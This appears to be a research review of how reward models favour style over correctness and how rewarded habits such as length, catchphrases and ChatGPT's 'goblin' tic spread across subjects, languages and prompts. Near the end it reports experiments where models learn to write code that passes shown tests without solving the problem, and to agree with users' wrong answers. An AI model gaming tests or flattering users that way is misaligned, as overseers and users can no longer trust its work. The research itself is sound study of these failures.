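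Other benchmarks can accidentally give credit for style. *UNMASK* found that, in the mathematics part of RewardBench 2, a didactic opening predicted which answers the benchmark counts as correct. A reward model could gain points there by rating didactic answers higher.

### Does the preference come from other subjects?

RM-Bench shows that style can outweigh correctness even where correctness is objective. It doesn't show that reward models learned this preference from chat data and transferred it to other domains. Many preference datasets, including Skywork-Reward-V2's, contain mathematics and code. If the winning solutions in such data tend to be longer, a reward model can learn to favour length from the mathematics itself.

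Reward models built for mathematics can also have a length bias. *CoLD* (2025) developed a correction for models that score a solution step by step and tend to favour longer steps. The correction improved accuracy and shortened answers in fields including economics, biology and philosophy when it was applied to a model that covers many subjects. This suggests a similar bias in all of these fields, but it could have arisen separately in each.

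A cleaner test would train a reward model only on chat and then measure its style preference in mathematics and code. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) comes close to this, training six language models on general chat comparisons and testing them on mathematics and code. It also trained them on mathematics and tested them on chat and code. But it measured how often they chose the better answer, which doesn't separate errors caused by a style preference from other errors.

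The full RM-Bench results contain a rougher version of the missing test. They include eight 13-billion-parameter models, a reward model and a DPO policy for each of four datasets cut to 60,000 comparisons. The datasets are HH-RLHF (conversations judged for helpfulness and harmlessness), Stack Exchange (technical questions), Nectar (answers ranked by GPT-4) and Chatbot Arena (votes from the site now called LMArena). The DPO policies' probabilities supply their scores. The table gives the gap between easy and hard accuracy (easy minus hard, in points), followed by normal accuracy. A negative gap means the model favoured the plainer style.

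| Data and method | Gap, chat | Gap, maths | Gap, code | Normal, chat | Normal, maths | Normal, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, reward model | 8 | 35 | 14 | 60% | 56% | 51% |
| HH-RLHF, DPO | −13 | −27 | −11 | 71% | 51% | 53% |
| Stack Exchange, reward model | 69 | 70 | 58 | 67% | 51% | 54% |
| Stack Exchange, DPO | 48 | 26 | 46 | 73% | 50% | 55% |
| Nectar, reward model | 59 | −32 | −11 | 48% | 48% | 49% |
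| Nectar, DPO | 75 | 44 | 65 | 64% | 53% | 53% |
| Chatbot Arena, reward model | 75 | 74 | 68 | 54% | 51% | 51% |
| Chatbot Arena, DPO | 75 | 34 | 67 | 76% | 54% | 49% |

In seven of the eight models, the style preference has the same direction in all three domains. The DPO model trained on HH-RLHF favours plainer answers in all of them, which is hard to explain by a general preference for long solutions in mathematics. Normal accuracy reaches 76% in chat but stays between 48% and 56% in mathematics and code. The Chatbot Arena reward model is the most extreme case. Its strong preference for style is almost the same in every domain, and it has almost no ability to pick the correct answer in any of them.

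This is suggestive evidence for transfer, but it has two weaknesses. Any of the datasets may contain mathematics or code, and Stack Exchange contains plenty of code. The models are also old and may have been unable to solve the problems, in which case they could not have scored answers by correctness.

The preference doesn't always carry over. The Nectar reward model favoured richer style in chat and plainer style in mathematics and code. In chat, InternLM2-20B, another model from 2024, chose correctly in 92% of easy comparisons and 24% of hard ones. In mathematics, it chose correctly in 65% of easy comparisons and 67% of hard ones. A smaller InternLM2 model showed a similar contrast, and these two had the highest normal accuracy in mathematics of all the models tested. Perhaps they relied less on style in mathematics because they could recognise more of the errors. But both had even higher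 normal accuracy in chat, where style affected them strongly, so the ability to recognise errors can't be the whole explanation.

### What automatic checking changes

For mathematics and code, developers can replace the reward model during policy training with a program that checks the final answer or runs tests. The program gives no credit for headings or confidence, so better presentation can't raise a wrong answer's score. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects a model's answers on other tasks. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base with the same algorithm and 5,000 prompts each, changing only the prompts and the source of the reward. The reward model was the 8-billion-parameter Llama model from Skywork-Reward-V2, which is fairly resistant to style.

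The table shows the median length of answers to AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, and their length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo. The last column shows accuracy on 500 competition mathematics problems. "Web" means questions with known answers from many subjects, mostly scientific.

| Training prompts and reward | Tokens per general answer | Win rate | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 668 | 4.3% | 71.6% |
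| Mathematics or web, checker (two runs) | 434–440 | 29.9–35.1% | 77.6–79.8% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 400 | 34.3% | 78.8% |
| Web, reward model | 528 | 47.8% | 78.6% |
| Half mathematics, half chat, reward model | 665 | 54.0% | 78.6% |
| Chat, reward model | 729 | 61.2% | 79.2% |

Training with a checker made the general answers about a third shorter. Training with the reward model on mathematics problems did too, so the checker doesn't fully explain the shorter answers. Answers grew longer as the training prompts became more open-ended. On ArenaHard, the more demanding set of requests, the starting model's median answer was 613 tokens long. The models trained with a checker had longer medians, at 734 and 740 tokens, and the model trained on chat with the reward model had the longest, at 970.

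The extra length appeared mostly in chat. On the competition problems, every trained model's median answer was between 433 and 557 tokens, compared with 466 for the starting model. A policy can evidently learn to write longer answers in chat without doing the same in mathematics, at least when style doesn't easily change the reward model's scores. The test also required step-by-step reasoning and a boxed final answer, which made a habit from chat less likely to appear.

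Much of the added length was probably useful. After an adjustment for length and formatting, the model trained on chat won 77.0% of its ArenaHard comparisons, while the one trained on mathematics with a checker won 62.8%. Training on chat with the reward model also improved performance in mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics with a checker, although only 4.4% of the chat prompts were mathematical. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may have learned something about correctness and good reasoning along with its other preferences.

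A model can improve at mathematics without being rewarded for correct answers, so a gain doesn't prove that the reward measured correctness. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with a reward only for using the required answer format and writing a suitable length. The model still improved, and on some unfamiliar reasoning tasks it did better than a model trained with a correctness reward. A reward for presentation can apparently bring out abilities that a model already has.

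Automatic checking therefore removes the reward for style only where it replaces the reward model. Models trained with a checker alone remained well behind in chat, so developers often combine both kinds of reward. When Yin and colleagues kept the checker for half of the prompts and used the reward model on chat prompts for the other half, the median ArenaHard answer grew from 740 to 802 tokens. Even in mathematics and code, a checker scores only the result. A program that is mostly comments passes the same tests as one with no comments, and a correct final answer earns full credit however long the explanation is.

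## Do stylistic habits cross from one language to another?

Answer length seems to carry over from one language to another. In one experiment, preference training on English comparisons alone nearly doubled the average length of a model's answers on a test in five languages. The evidence for formatting is less direct, and for tone and stock phrases it is mostly anecdotal. Models also carry over some of what they learn about content, so an improvement in a new language could come from changes in style or in content.

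### Which features survive translation

Suppose a reward model has learned from English comparisons to favour long, friendly answers with bulleted lists and the word "delve". If someone translates such an answer into Korean, it keeps its bulleted list, with the same line breaks and asterisks, and is still longer than a short answer translated alongside it. The character count changes, but this matters little because a reward model normally compares answers in the same language.

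Friendliness transfers less reliably, since a tone that seems warm in English may seem overfamiliar in Korean. The word "delve" does not transfer at all. Korean has words with a similar meaning, but the reward model will favour them only if it represents them similarly to "delve".

Tests that use translated answers can be hard to interpret, because a reward model that picks the better answer in Korean may have picked it for its meaning or for its length.

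### What English preference training does in other languages

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, provide the most direct measurements. They compared two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained only on demonstrations and the other also trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, a set of about 60,000 English comparisons labelled by AI. Both versions answered AlpacaEval requests in five languages, and GPT-4 compared their answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. The length-adjusted win rate corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers.

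| Language | Win rate before DPO | Win rate after | Length-adjusted before | Length-adjusted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6.3% | 17.4% | 9.0% | 17.2% |
| Spanish | 3.8% | 12.4% | 6.3% | 11.3% |
| Russian | 3.3% | 13.8% | 4.0% | 11.1% |
| German | 2.6% | 11.9% | 3.7% | 10.2% |
| French | 3.3% | 13.1% | 4.7% | 11.6% |

The average answer became 89% longer. Yang and colleagues report this figure next to win rates averaged over the five languages, so it presumably covers all five too. English alone could hardly account for the increase, because English answers would have had to become more than five times as long if they had started at the average length.

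Outside English, the average gain in win rate was 86% of the English gain, or 77% when win rates were adjusted for length. This would fit with length carrying over slightly better than other qualities, but the difference is small and comes from one model.

After the English preference training, the model also did better on translated multiple-choice tests, where writing more doesn't help, so something besides length carried over. Averaged over the five languages, its score rose from 42.7% to 46.5% on ARC, a set of school science questions, and from 29.1% to 34.8% on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. The five languages include English, so the gains in the others may have been smaller.

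Yang and colleagues then used the English-trained model to label new comparisons in all five languages. The model wrote ten answers to each prompt, and each answer's score depended on how much DPO training in English had raised its probability. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a new training pair. In one version, they also subtracted a length penalty from the scores, set so that preferred and rejected answers were about equally long. The table gives averages over the five languages, with length relative to the model before any preference training.

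| Model | Length | Win rate | Length-adjusted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 100 | 3.8% | 5.6% |
| After English DPO | 189 | 13.7% | 12.3% |
| One more round, no length penalty | 276 | 23.1% | 14.3% |
| One more round, length penalty | 225 | 21.9% | 16.5% |
| Two more rounds, length penalty | 251 | 26.4% | 18.2% |

Answers grew by another 46% in a single round without the penalty, compared with 19% with it, and the penalty also led to a higher length-adjusted win rate. The English-trained scores evidently had a length bias that made the new labels worse.

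The scores were also a weaker guide to quality outside English. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o judge 100 pairs in each language. GPT-4o agreed with 71% of the English labels, but with only 54% to 57% in the four other languages when the prompt and answers were both in the same language. Agreement rose to between 61% and 69% when the prompt was in English and the answers were still in the other language. The model had therefore learned something useful about foreign-language answers, but applied it much better when the prompt was in English. The scores included the length penalty, so length can't explain much of the agreement. Each figure has a margin of error of about ten points, although the drop appears in all four languages.

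### Can a reward model judge a language it has no labels for?

In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) trained reward models in one language and used them to improve policies in another. They tested this on summarisation in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese, and on open-ended dialogue in English, Spanish and Russian. For summarisation, they used the reward model both in reinforcement learning and to pick the best of several samples. Reinforcement learning worked poorly for dialogue, so there they relied on picking the best sample.

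Policies generally improved even when the reward model came from another language. In the best cases, human judges preferred the new answers to the starting model's more than 70% of the time. The reward models were weak, however. A Vietnamese one was no better in its own language than always predicting the more common label, yet it guided policies in other languages well. Neither the similarity of two languages nor their share of the training text predicted how well a reward model would transfer between them.

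A preference for length could produce this pattern, so Wu and colleagues compared their reward models with a rule based only on length. In dialogue, the rule always picks the longer answer or always the shorter one, whichever worked better on the training data. It sometimes beat the reward models. The reward models agreed with the rule on 72.6% of the test items, compared with the 56.6% expected from their accuracy alone. Length clearly doesn't explain all their choices, since they disagreed with the rule on over a quarter of the items. But the win rates aren't adjusted for length, and human judges may have liked longer answers too, so part of the improvement could have come from length.

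Some shortcuts apparently don't transfer between languages. Policies sometimes improved more with a reward model from another language than with one from their own. Wu and colleagues suggest that a Spanish reward model may give undeserved credit to certain Spanish words, which a Spanish policy can learn to use but a Russian one can't. To test this, they predicted reward scores from the words in each summary, ignoring word order. The words explained 65% of the variation when the reward model scored summaries in its own language and 63% when it scored those in another. The difference is in the expected direction but too small to be strong evidence. Longer summaries also contain more words, so length may account for part of both figures.

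Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, machine-translated 86,000 English preference comparisons into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They then trained a separate reward model on each version, so the training data differed only in language. They tested the models on a translated version of RewardBench, whose reasoning category covers mathematics and programming. The table shows accuracy for models based on Llama-3.2-3B.

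| Test language | Chat, own-language training | Chat, English training | Reasoning, own-language training | Reasoning, English training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 79.1% | 86.3% | 65.5% | 72.4% |
| Italian | 75.4% | 83.0% | 65.7% | 75.1% |
| Korean | 69.6% | 69.8% | 60.1% | 73.0% |
| Chinese | 68.7% | 54.7% | 52.6% | 79.3% |

The English-trained model did better in every language, by 4.3 to 6.0 points averaged over all categories. A second set of models, based on Qwen2.5-3B, gave similar results with smaller gains.

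In Chinese, English training helped most in mathematics and programming, with accuracy of 79.3% in reasoning and 54.7% in chat, which is not far above chance. If only style crossed between languages, it should have helped least there. But Python code is much the same in Chinese and English answers, so the English-trained model may have been judging familiar material. Machine translation may also have damaged the code and formulas in the Chinese training data. And the benchmark doesn't separate style from correctness as RM-Bench does, so the good accuracy in reasoning could still come partly from style.

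Larger reward models are also less accurate in other languages than in English. Hong and colleagues tested four, including GPT-4o acting as a judge. The models scored 87% to 90% on the benchmark in English, 79% to 83% in Spanish and 70% to 74% in Chinese. Faulty translations probably caused some of the drop.

Hong and colleagues also used the 3-billion-parameter reward models to choose training answers for a policy. English-trained reward models raised the policy's win rate in all four other languages, by as much as 9.3 points in Spanish, and did at least as well as reward models trained in the policy's own language. An AI judge picked the winners, and such judges often favour longer answers, so these figures don't measure how much of the improvement was in content.

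Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, tried to improve transfer by using unlabeled text in the new language. They machine-translated English questions and answers from three Reddit forums, on legal advice, science and simple explanations, into Korean, Thai and Chinese. A reward model trained only on the English labels averaged 62% accuracy in these languages. Their method, DIAL, raised the average to 66%, about the same accuracy as a model trained on labels in the target language.

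DIAL adds a second output, called a critic, which measures how far apart the network's internal representations of the two languages are. The rest of the network learns to reduce that distance while it also learns the English preferences. Korean answers then have representations close to those of similar English answers, so the English preferences apply to both.

Bringing the data in the two languages closer together doesn't remove a shortcut that works in both. If the winning answers on the English forums tend to be longer, their Korean translations will be too, so a preference for length will be just as accurate in Korean. Wu and Choudhury prove that the error in the new language is at most the English error plus a multiple of the distance between the two sets of data. That guarantee covers only accuracy, which a reward model can achieve by using a shortcut.

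Wu and Choudhury did test one shortcut, in a game where the model picks the odd one out from five foods. When every training example had four fruits and one other food, ordinary training could teach the model to avoid fruit. It then did about as well as guessing on vegetables and other foods, while DIAL usually found the odd one out. Unlabeled examples can help expose this shortcut because avoiding fruit stops working on the new foods. Judging by length would still work on translated Reddit answers, so unlabeled translations may not expose it in the same way. Wu and Choudhury acknowledge that DIAL can still learn a shortcut if it matches the wrong things, such as fruit in one set with vegetables in the other.

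### Exact words and shared meaning

For a preference to reach a new language, the model has to represent something in the same way in both. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* works out how this happens in an ordinary reward model, which calculates its score from a hidden representation, a list of numbers that the network produces from the prompt and the answer. Call that list h. If training changes only the final scoring layer, one training step on a pair changes the reward of any new answer in proportion to

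h(new) · [h(chosen) − h(rejected)]

where the dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. Anything the chosen and rejected answers have in common cancels out.

A simple representation might describe each answer with two numbers, one for length and one for language, where English is 1 and Korean is −1. If the chosen English answer is (2, 1) and the shorter rejected one is (1, 1), the difference is (1, 0), so only length affects the reward. A long Korean answer at (2, −1) gains 2 units of reward, and a short one at (1, −1) gains 1. The reward model therefore prefers long Korean answers even though it was trained only on an English comparison. A preference for correctness would also transfer if the network represented correctness the same way in both languages. If the network can detect mistakes in English but not in Korean, that preference won't affect the scores of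 Korean answers.

The reward model inside a DPO policy works differently, because it computes its score from the probabilities of an answer's exact tokens. The probabilities for the next token must add up to 1, so making one token more likely makes its alternatives less likely. Training can therefore lower the score of an answer that means the same as the preferred one but uses different words.

An experiment with short answers shows how large this effect can be. It trained ordinary reward models and reward models based on token probabilities to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed. Both kinds ranked the original answers perfectly. When the answers were reworded, the ordinary models stayed at 100%, but those based on token probabilities fell to about 2%, which means they almost always preferred the answer that disagreed. The ordinary models had learned a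 simple piece of meaning, agreement, and could recognise it in new wording.

The difference was smaller on realistic data. After training on UltraFeedback, ordinary reward models' average accuracy fell from 75.2% on unaltered answers to 66.5% on a mixture of reworded answers and French and Spanish translations. The accuracy of reward models based on token probabilities fell from 64.6% to 60.2%. Rewording and translation change the tokens but usually preserve the relative length of two answers and much of their layout, so style may account for some of the remaining accuracy.

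Reliance on exact tokens should limit the transfer of content between languages more than the transfer of formatting. A Spanish explanation shares few words with its English equivalent, but both can contain the same line breaks, numerals, asterisks and end-of-answer marker. This may help explain why English DPO lengthened the answers in Yang and colleagues' experiment even though token-based rewards transfer poorly to new wording.

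Hong and colleagues fed the same passages in five languages into their reward models and measured how similar the representations were. The representations in English-trained models stayed closest to those in the original language model, while training on Korean made the five languages' representations most similar to each other. Hong and colleagues argue that this loss of variety makes a reward model generalise worse, since the English-trained models also had the best overall accuracy. But the evidence is a correlation across a few models, and poor translations could have caused both the loss of variety and the lower accuracy.

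DIAL also pushes languages together, yet it improved accuracy. The difference may be that DIAL trains on labeled answers at the same time, which pushes the network to keep good and bad answers apart. In Wu and Choudhury's plots of the legal advice data, ordinary English training separated winning answers from losing ones in English but left them mixed in Korean. DIAL separated them in both languages. Such plots can mislead because they reduce many dimensions to two, but these are consistent with the accuracy figures. None of this work identifies which part of a representation encodes length, tone or correctness, so it can't show that style features are the ones the languages share.

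### Preferences in creative writing

Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Correctness* that reward models that judged English writing well did not consistently judge Chinese writing well, which suggests that preferences do not cross easily between languages. They collected 1,200 pairs of English texts and 600 pairs of Chinese texts, including stories, poems and advertisements, which trained annotators scored for creativity, style and emotional effect. They removed texts with factual or serious grammatical errors, and pairs with large differences in length.

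Four of seven reward models were more accurate in English and three in Chinese, one of them by only 0.1 points. Ying and colleagues attribute the differences to each model's training data. Two of the models have almost identical English results in every genre, which looks like a copying error, so the four-to-three count may be wrong. The discussion also gives 62.5% as the best accuracy for a reward model in both languages, but the results include one with 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese. The 62.5% figure belongs to a model that scored nearly the same in both languages.

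The study is good evidence that judgement of creative quality doesn't carry over uniformly. It is much weaker evidence about length, because the way pairs were selected removed most of the length cues a shortcut could use. The four reward models that give a score without first reasoning averaged 52.7%, little better than guessing, which is roughly what one would expect if they depend heavily on errors and length to tell answers apart. The prompts and annotators also differed between the two languages, so a model could apply the same criteria in both and still agree with the annotators more often in one.

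A clearer test of style would be to translate the RM-Bench answers and compare the gap between easy and hard accuracy in each language. If normal accuracy fell while the gap stayed the same, that would show that style carries over better than correctness.

### "I will catch you steadily"

In 2026, ChatGPT became known for using the phrase 我会稳稳地接住你 ("I will catch you steadily") in its Chinese answers. WIRED's *ChatGPT Has 'Goblin' Mania in the US* reported in May that the phrase had become a meme on the Chinese internet. One picture showed ChatGPT as an inflatable rescue airbag, waiting to catch people.

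中华网's *网络流行语稳稳地接住你是什么梗？* (2026), an explainer on a Chinese news portal, traces the ordinary use of 稳稳地接住你 ("steadily catch you") to counselling and sentimental fiction, where it means accepting someone's distress without judgement. According to the explainer, ChatGPT also used the phrase when people asked for help with mathematics problems, work plans or corrections to its own mistakes. These reports rest largely on screenshots that users shared because they were funny, so they can't show how common the phrase is in answers about mathematics.

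One explanation is that "I will catch you steadily" is an overly literal translation of "I've got you", a short and natural way to offer support in English. Index.vn's *ChatGPT's "I will catch you" line unsettles millions of Chinese users*, an account of the WIRED article, adds that Chinese linguists have noticed other English patterns in the chatbot's sentences, such as too many prepositions. If this explanation is right, the meaning and reassuring tone of the English phrase carried over into Chinese.

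The other explanation is training feedback. Max Spero, the head of Pangram, which makes software to detect AI writing, told WIRED that models usually come to overuse a phrase during the stage when developers give them feedback on their answers. A phrase can be good once and irritating by the tenth time, but feedback on one answer at a time doesn't capture the repetition. Each comparison used to train a reward model can slightly raise the phrase's score, and none lowers it for appearing in thousands of other conversations.

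The two explanations are compatible. Translation could explain the phrase's odd wording, which feedback alone does not. Feedback could explain why the phrase spread so widely, including to answers about mathematics, where there is no reason to expect an awkward translation. Feedback could also have produced the habit entirely within Chinese, if Chinese-speaking annotators or an AI judge rewarded the phrase in emotional conversations. The habit would then have spread from one subject to another without crossing between languages.

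Neither WIRED's sources nor the later accounts had access to the training data, so the origin of the phrase remains uncertain. It would help to count "I've got you" and its equivalents in several languages across successive versions of ChatGPT. If all of them became more common together, the more likely cause would be a shared preference for reassurance. If only the Chinese phrase did, the cause would more likely be in the Chinese data.

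## What happens when a style is rewarded in only one setting?

A style rewarded in one setting often appears in others, but it can also stay almost entirely where the model learned it. The origin of ChatGPT's Chinese catchphrase is still uncertain, but OpenAI, in *Where the goblins came from* (2026), traced a similar habit in English to a single reward. Other researchers have deliberately taught models a habit in one setting, then looked for it elsewhere.

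### The goblins

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI searched ChatGPT's answers for verbal tics, and included "goblin" and "gremlin" at the request of a safety researcher who had seen a few instances of them. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in metaphors.

A bigger increase in goblin mentions came with GPT-5.4, and it was concentrated in Nerdy, one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy's system prompt instructed the model to be a playful and nerdy mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, which made goblins about 78 times as common per response in Nerdy as in the rest of ChatGPT.

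The prompt's request for playful language could explain some of this, but not why goblins became more common from one model to the next. OpenAI suspected the training behind the personality, so it compared answers the model wrote during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited.

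OpenAI doesn't explain why the reward worked this way. Creature metaphors are playful, so a reward for playfulness could favour them even if nobody intended it to. The answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways. In either case, training makes everything in the rewarded answer more likely, including the goblins.

More surprisingly, creature words also became more common in answers written without the Nerdy prompt, even though OpenAI applied the reward only when the prompt was present. The relative increase was nearly the same with and without it. For example, if the share of answers mentioning goblins had risen from 1% to 4% with the prompt, it might have risen from 0.1% to 0.4% without it. A habit can therefore grow by a similar proportion in other settings and still be much more common where it started.

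The released models show a less even pattern. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* gives figures from OpenAI's chart comparing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2. Goblin mentions rose by 3,881% in the Nerdy personality, 737% in Quirky, 265% in Friendly and 64% in the default one, and fell in Efficient and Professional. This is hard to reconcile with a nearly equal rise during training, although the two comparisons measure different things, since released models differ by more than one stage of training. The order of the personalities also suggests that a prompt's tone affects how much of the habit appears, because a request for quirkiness leaves more room for goblins than a request for efficiency.

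### Two routes

A style rewarded in only one setting can spread to others in two ways. In direct transfer, reinforcement learning under one prompt changes weights that the model also uses under other prompts. In reuse, developers train a new model on text that an earlier model wrote, and the new model imitates the habits in that text. Reuse is easier to explain because the training data for the new setting contains examples of the habit.

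OpenAI thinks reward and copying reinforced each other in a feedback loop. A reward for playfulness favours some answers that contain a tic, so the model produces the tic more often. Developers then use some of the model's outputs as demonstrations or preference data, and training on these makes the tic more frequent still. Copying alone would probably keep the tic at about the same rate, since a model that imitates text with goblins in 1% of answers should learn to use them in about 1%. The rate climbs only if something favours the tic again, such as another round of the same reward or a filter that selects the liveliest answers. Copying can still spread the tic to new settings, for instance if developers keep an answer but drop the personality prompt that produced it.

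The parallel rise during training is the best evidence for direct transfer. Reuse is unlikely to explain it, because developers normally assemble demonstrations between training runs. But OpenAI reports no comparison run without the Nerdy reward, so another reward that also favoured creatures could still explain the rise.

The evidence for reuse comes from GPT-5.5. OpenAI searched the demonstrations used to train it and found many that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. This is consistent with reuse but doesn't prove it, because GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI found the cause, so the same reward may have acted on it directly.

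OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 dropped. Removing a prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so the drop shows how much the personality was contributing but isn't evidence about either route. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the data. Both changes were sensible, but because OpenAI made them together, a successor that didn't mention goblins wouldn't show which change mattered more. OpenAI also added an instruction for GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding agent, not to mention such creatures unless they were relevant.

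### Teaching goblins on purpose

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, recreated the goblin case with small models and varied only the system prompt. They had Qwen3-4B answer 10,000 varied requests as a playful mentor who must always mention a goblin. When asked for the time in Perth, for example, it cited the ancient wisdom of the goblins. They then fine-tuned separate copies of two models on these answers, each under one of 15 system prompts, and counted goblin mentions under that prompt and under others. The models learned by imitation, so the experiment tests how an existing habit spreads, not how a reward creates it.

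How far the style spread depended heavily on the training prompt. After training under "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others, which included a noir detective, a Python programmer and an instruction never to talk about goblins. With three other training prompts, the averages were 63.8% under the training prompt and 0.4% under others.

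Zhao and colleagues argue that a chat model has a default character that influences its answers under every prompt. In their view, training under a prompt close to this default changes the shared character, while training under a more unusual prompt mainly changes the response to that prompt. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal representations from those it has with no system prompt. Across 120 fine-tuned models and four habits, the further a prompt moved the representations, the more the habit trained under it was confined to that prompt. The correlation averaged 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B, though it varied between habits.

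One of the 15 prompts was the opening sentence of OpenAI's own Nerdy prompt, and after training under it, the habit stayed mostly confined to that prompt. The goblin rate was 61.9 percentage points higher there than under the other prompts. This does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's finding that the habit spread, because OpenAI reported relative increases, and even a tenfold increase in a very rare word barely shows in percentage points.

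ChatGPT's models have also been through many rounds of training, which may make a new habit spread further. Zhao and colleagues tested this by first teaching the goblin habit with no system prompt, then teaching it again under the three other prompts.

| Goblin training | Goblin rate under the three prompts | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| With no system prompt | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Under the three prompts | 63.8% | 0.4% |
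| With no system prompt, then under the three prompts | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Much of the 68.0% was there before the second round of training. But that round added about 22 points under prompts it never used, although on its own it had produced almost no goblins under those prompts. Earlier training on one habit could also make another spread more widely. After goblin training, a habit of agreeing with users' wrong answers became less tied to its training prompt, and the gap between that prompt and others shrank from 20.7 points to 7.4.

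Zhao and colleagues largely confined the goblins to the training prompt by repeating the helpful-assistant training with a penalty for changing the answers the model gives without a system prompt. The goblin rate fell from 39.4% to 4.5% under other prompts and rose slightly under the training prompt. Mixing in ordinary answers from the original model worked just as well. Reusing a model's outputs can therefore spread a habit or confine it, depending on whether those outputs contain the habit.

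In these tests, the goblins spread no more readily than habits that affect whether an answer is right. Zhao and colleagues also taught models to write code that passes the tests shown in the prompt without solving the problem. Qwen3-4B learned to do this in 69.0% of answers under the helpful-assistant prompt, and did it just as often under other prompts. In the test with three training prompts, the rate under other prompts was 27.0%, compared with 0.4% for goblins. Some of the cheating could have existed before training, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

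### Rewarding brevity in mathematics

Developers sometimes reward the opposite of wordiness, because long reasoning is expensive. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, proposed a reward that can be written as

R = accuracy × (1 − α · sigmoid(z)), where z = (length − mean length) / standard deviation

Accuracy is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean and standard deviation come from the model's correct answers to the same problem, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

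Suppose α is 0.4 and a model gives two correct answers, of 800 and 1,200 tokens. The mean is 1,000 and the standard deviation is 200, so z is −1 for the short answer and 1 for the long one. The sigmoid turns these into 0.27 and 0.73, which gives rewards of 0.89 and 0.71. A wrong answer gets 0 however short it is, and a correct one always gets more than 0.6 because the sigmoid never reaches 1. Correct answers of 8,000 and 12,000 tokens on a harder problem would get the same two rewards, so the formula doesn't penalize a model for needing longer answers on harder problems.

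As in GRPO, training then compares the rewards. The long answer's reward is 0.18 lower than the short one's, so the long answer becomes less likely even though it is correct. After 100 training steps, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model used about half as many tokens on school word problems, with similar accuracy. On competition problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), it used 16% fewer.

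In early 2026, two researchers used this reward to train Qwen3-4B on about 2,400 mathematics problems and tested it on other tasks. One task was to count the spelling mistakes in a text of about 2,500 tokens. The text contained one error, "independant". The original model was right in 94% of attempts, usually by going through the text word by word. After 100 training steps with α at 0.4, accuracy fell to 84%. In half of its wrong answers, the trained model had checked whole paragraphs at a time and found no mistakes. When the researchers told it to work step by step, it went back to checking each word.

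The model evidently learned to do more than leave out filler, since it chose a quicker method at the start of its reasoning on a task with no mathematics. But the evidence is thin, because the test used one text and about 100 attempts per model, which puts the drop at a little over two standard errors. The test also compared the trained model only with the original, not with a copy trained on the same problems without a length penalty, so the mathematics training itself may have caused part of the change.

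A test on code did include such a copy. The researchers asked models to move a method out of a class and return the complete revised code. A more heavily penalised model, whose output had shrunk to roughly 15% of its original length, did much worse on two of the tasks. It wrote the new function correctly and began copying the class, but often stopped just before where the old method had been. The methods it left out needed no changes. When the researchers reordered the code so that a later method did need editing, the model included it and its performance recovered.

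Other changes were milder. On requests involving fraud and deception, the model gave more curt refusals and fewer refusals with an explanation. On multiple-choice questions with a hint, when the model changed its answer to match the hint, it more often acknowledged relying on it. An AI judge compared the model's answers to 100 real chat requests with those of the copy trained without a penalty and found almost no difference, including in how much information they gave. The judge saw only the final answers, not the reasoning before them. Brevity learned in mathematics may have changed how the model reasons much more than how it presents the result.

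*Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) measures the spread of brevity more systematically. Qwen3-8B was trained on mathematics alone, with several kinds of length penalty, and tested on seven sets of problems. The table compares the run whose penalty shortened answers most with a run with effectively no penalty. Lengths are in tokens and include the reasoning.

| Test | Length, no penalty | Length, penalty | Reduction | Accuracy, no penalty | Accuracy, penalty |
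|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 4,388 | 1,734 | 60% | 94.0% | 92.2% |
| Mathematics (AIME 2025) | 15,707 | 7,475 | 52% | 67.0% | 50.2% |
| Graduate-level science | 6,712 | 3,011 | 55% | 55.9% | 53.8% |
| Common sense | 1,087 | 537 | 51% | 83.5% | 83.7% |
| Questions on long documents | 2,822 | 1,326 | 53% | 39.3% | 37.1% |
| Programming | 9,909 | 6,273 | 37% | 72.5% | 69.4% |

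Brevity carried over almost in full to science, common sense and long documents, and somewhat less to programming. The penalty is the likely cause, because the run without it used the same mathematics problems. Accuracy, however, fell most on the hard AIME problems, which belong to the subject the model trained on, and did not fall on common-sense questions. Shortening the reasoning apparently lowers accuracy when the answer depends on that reasoning.

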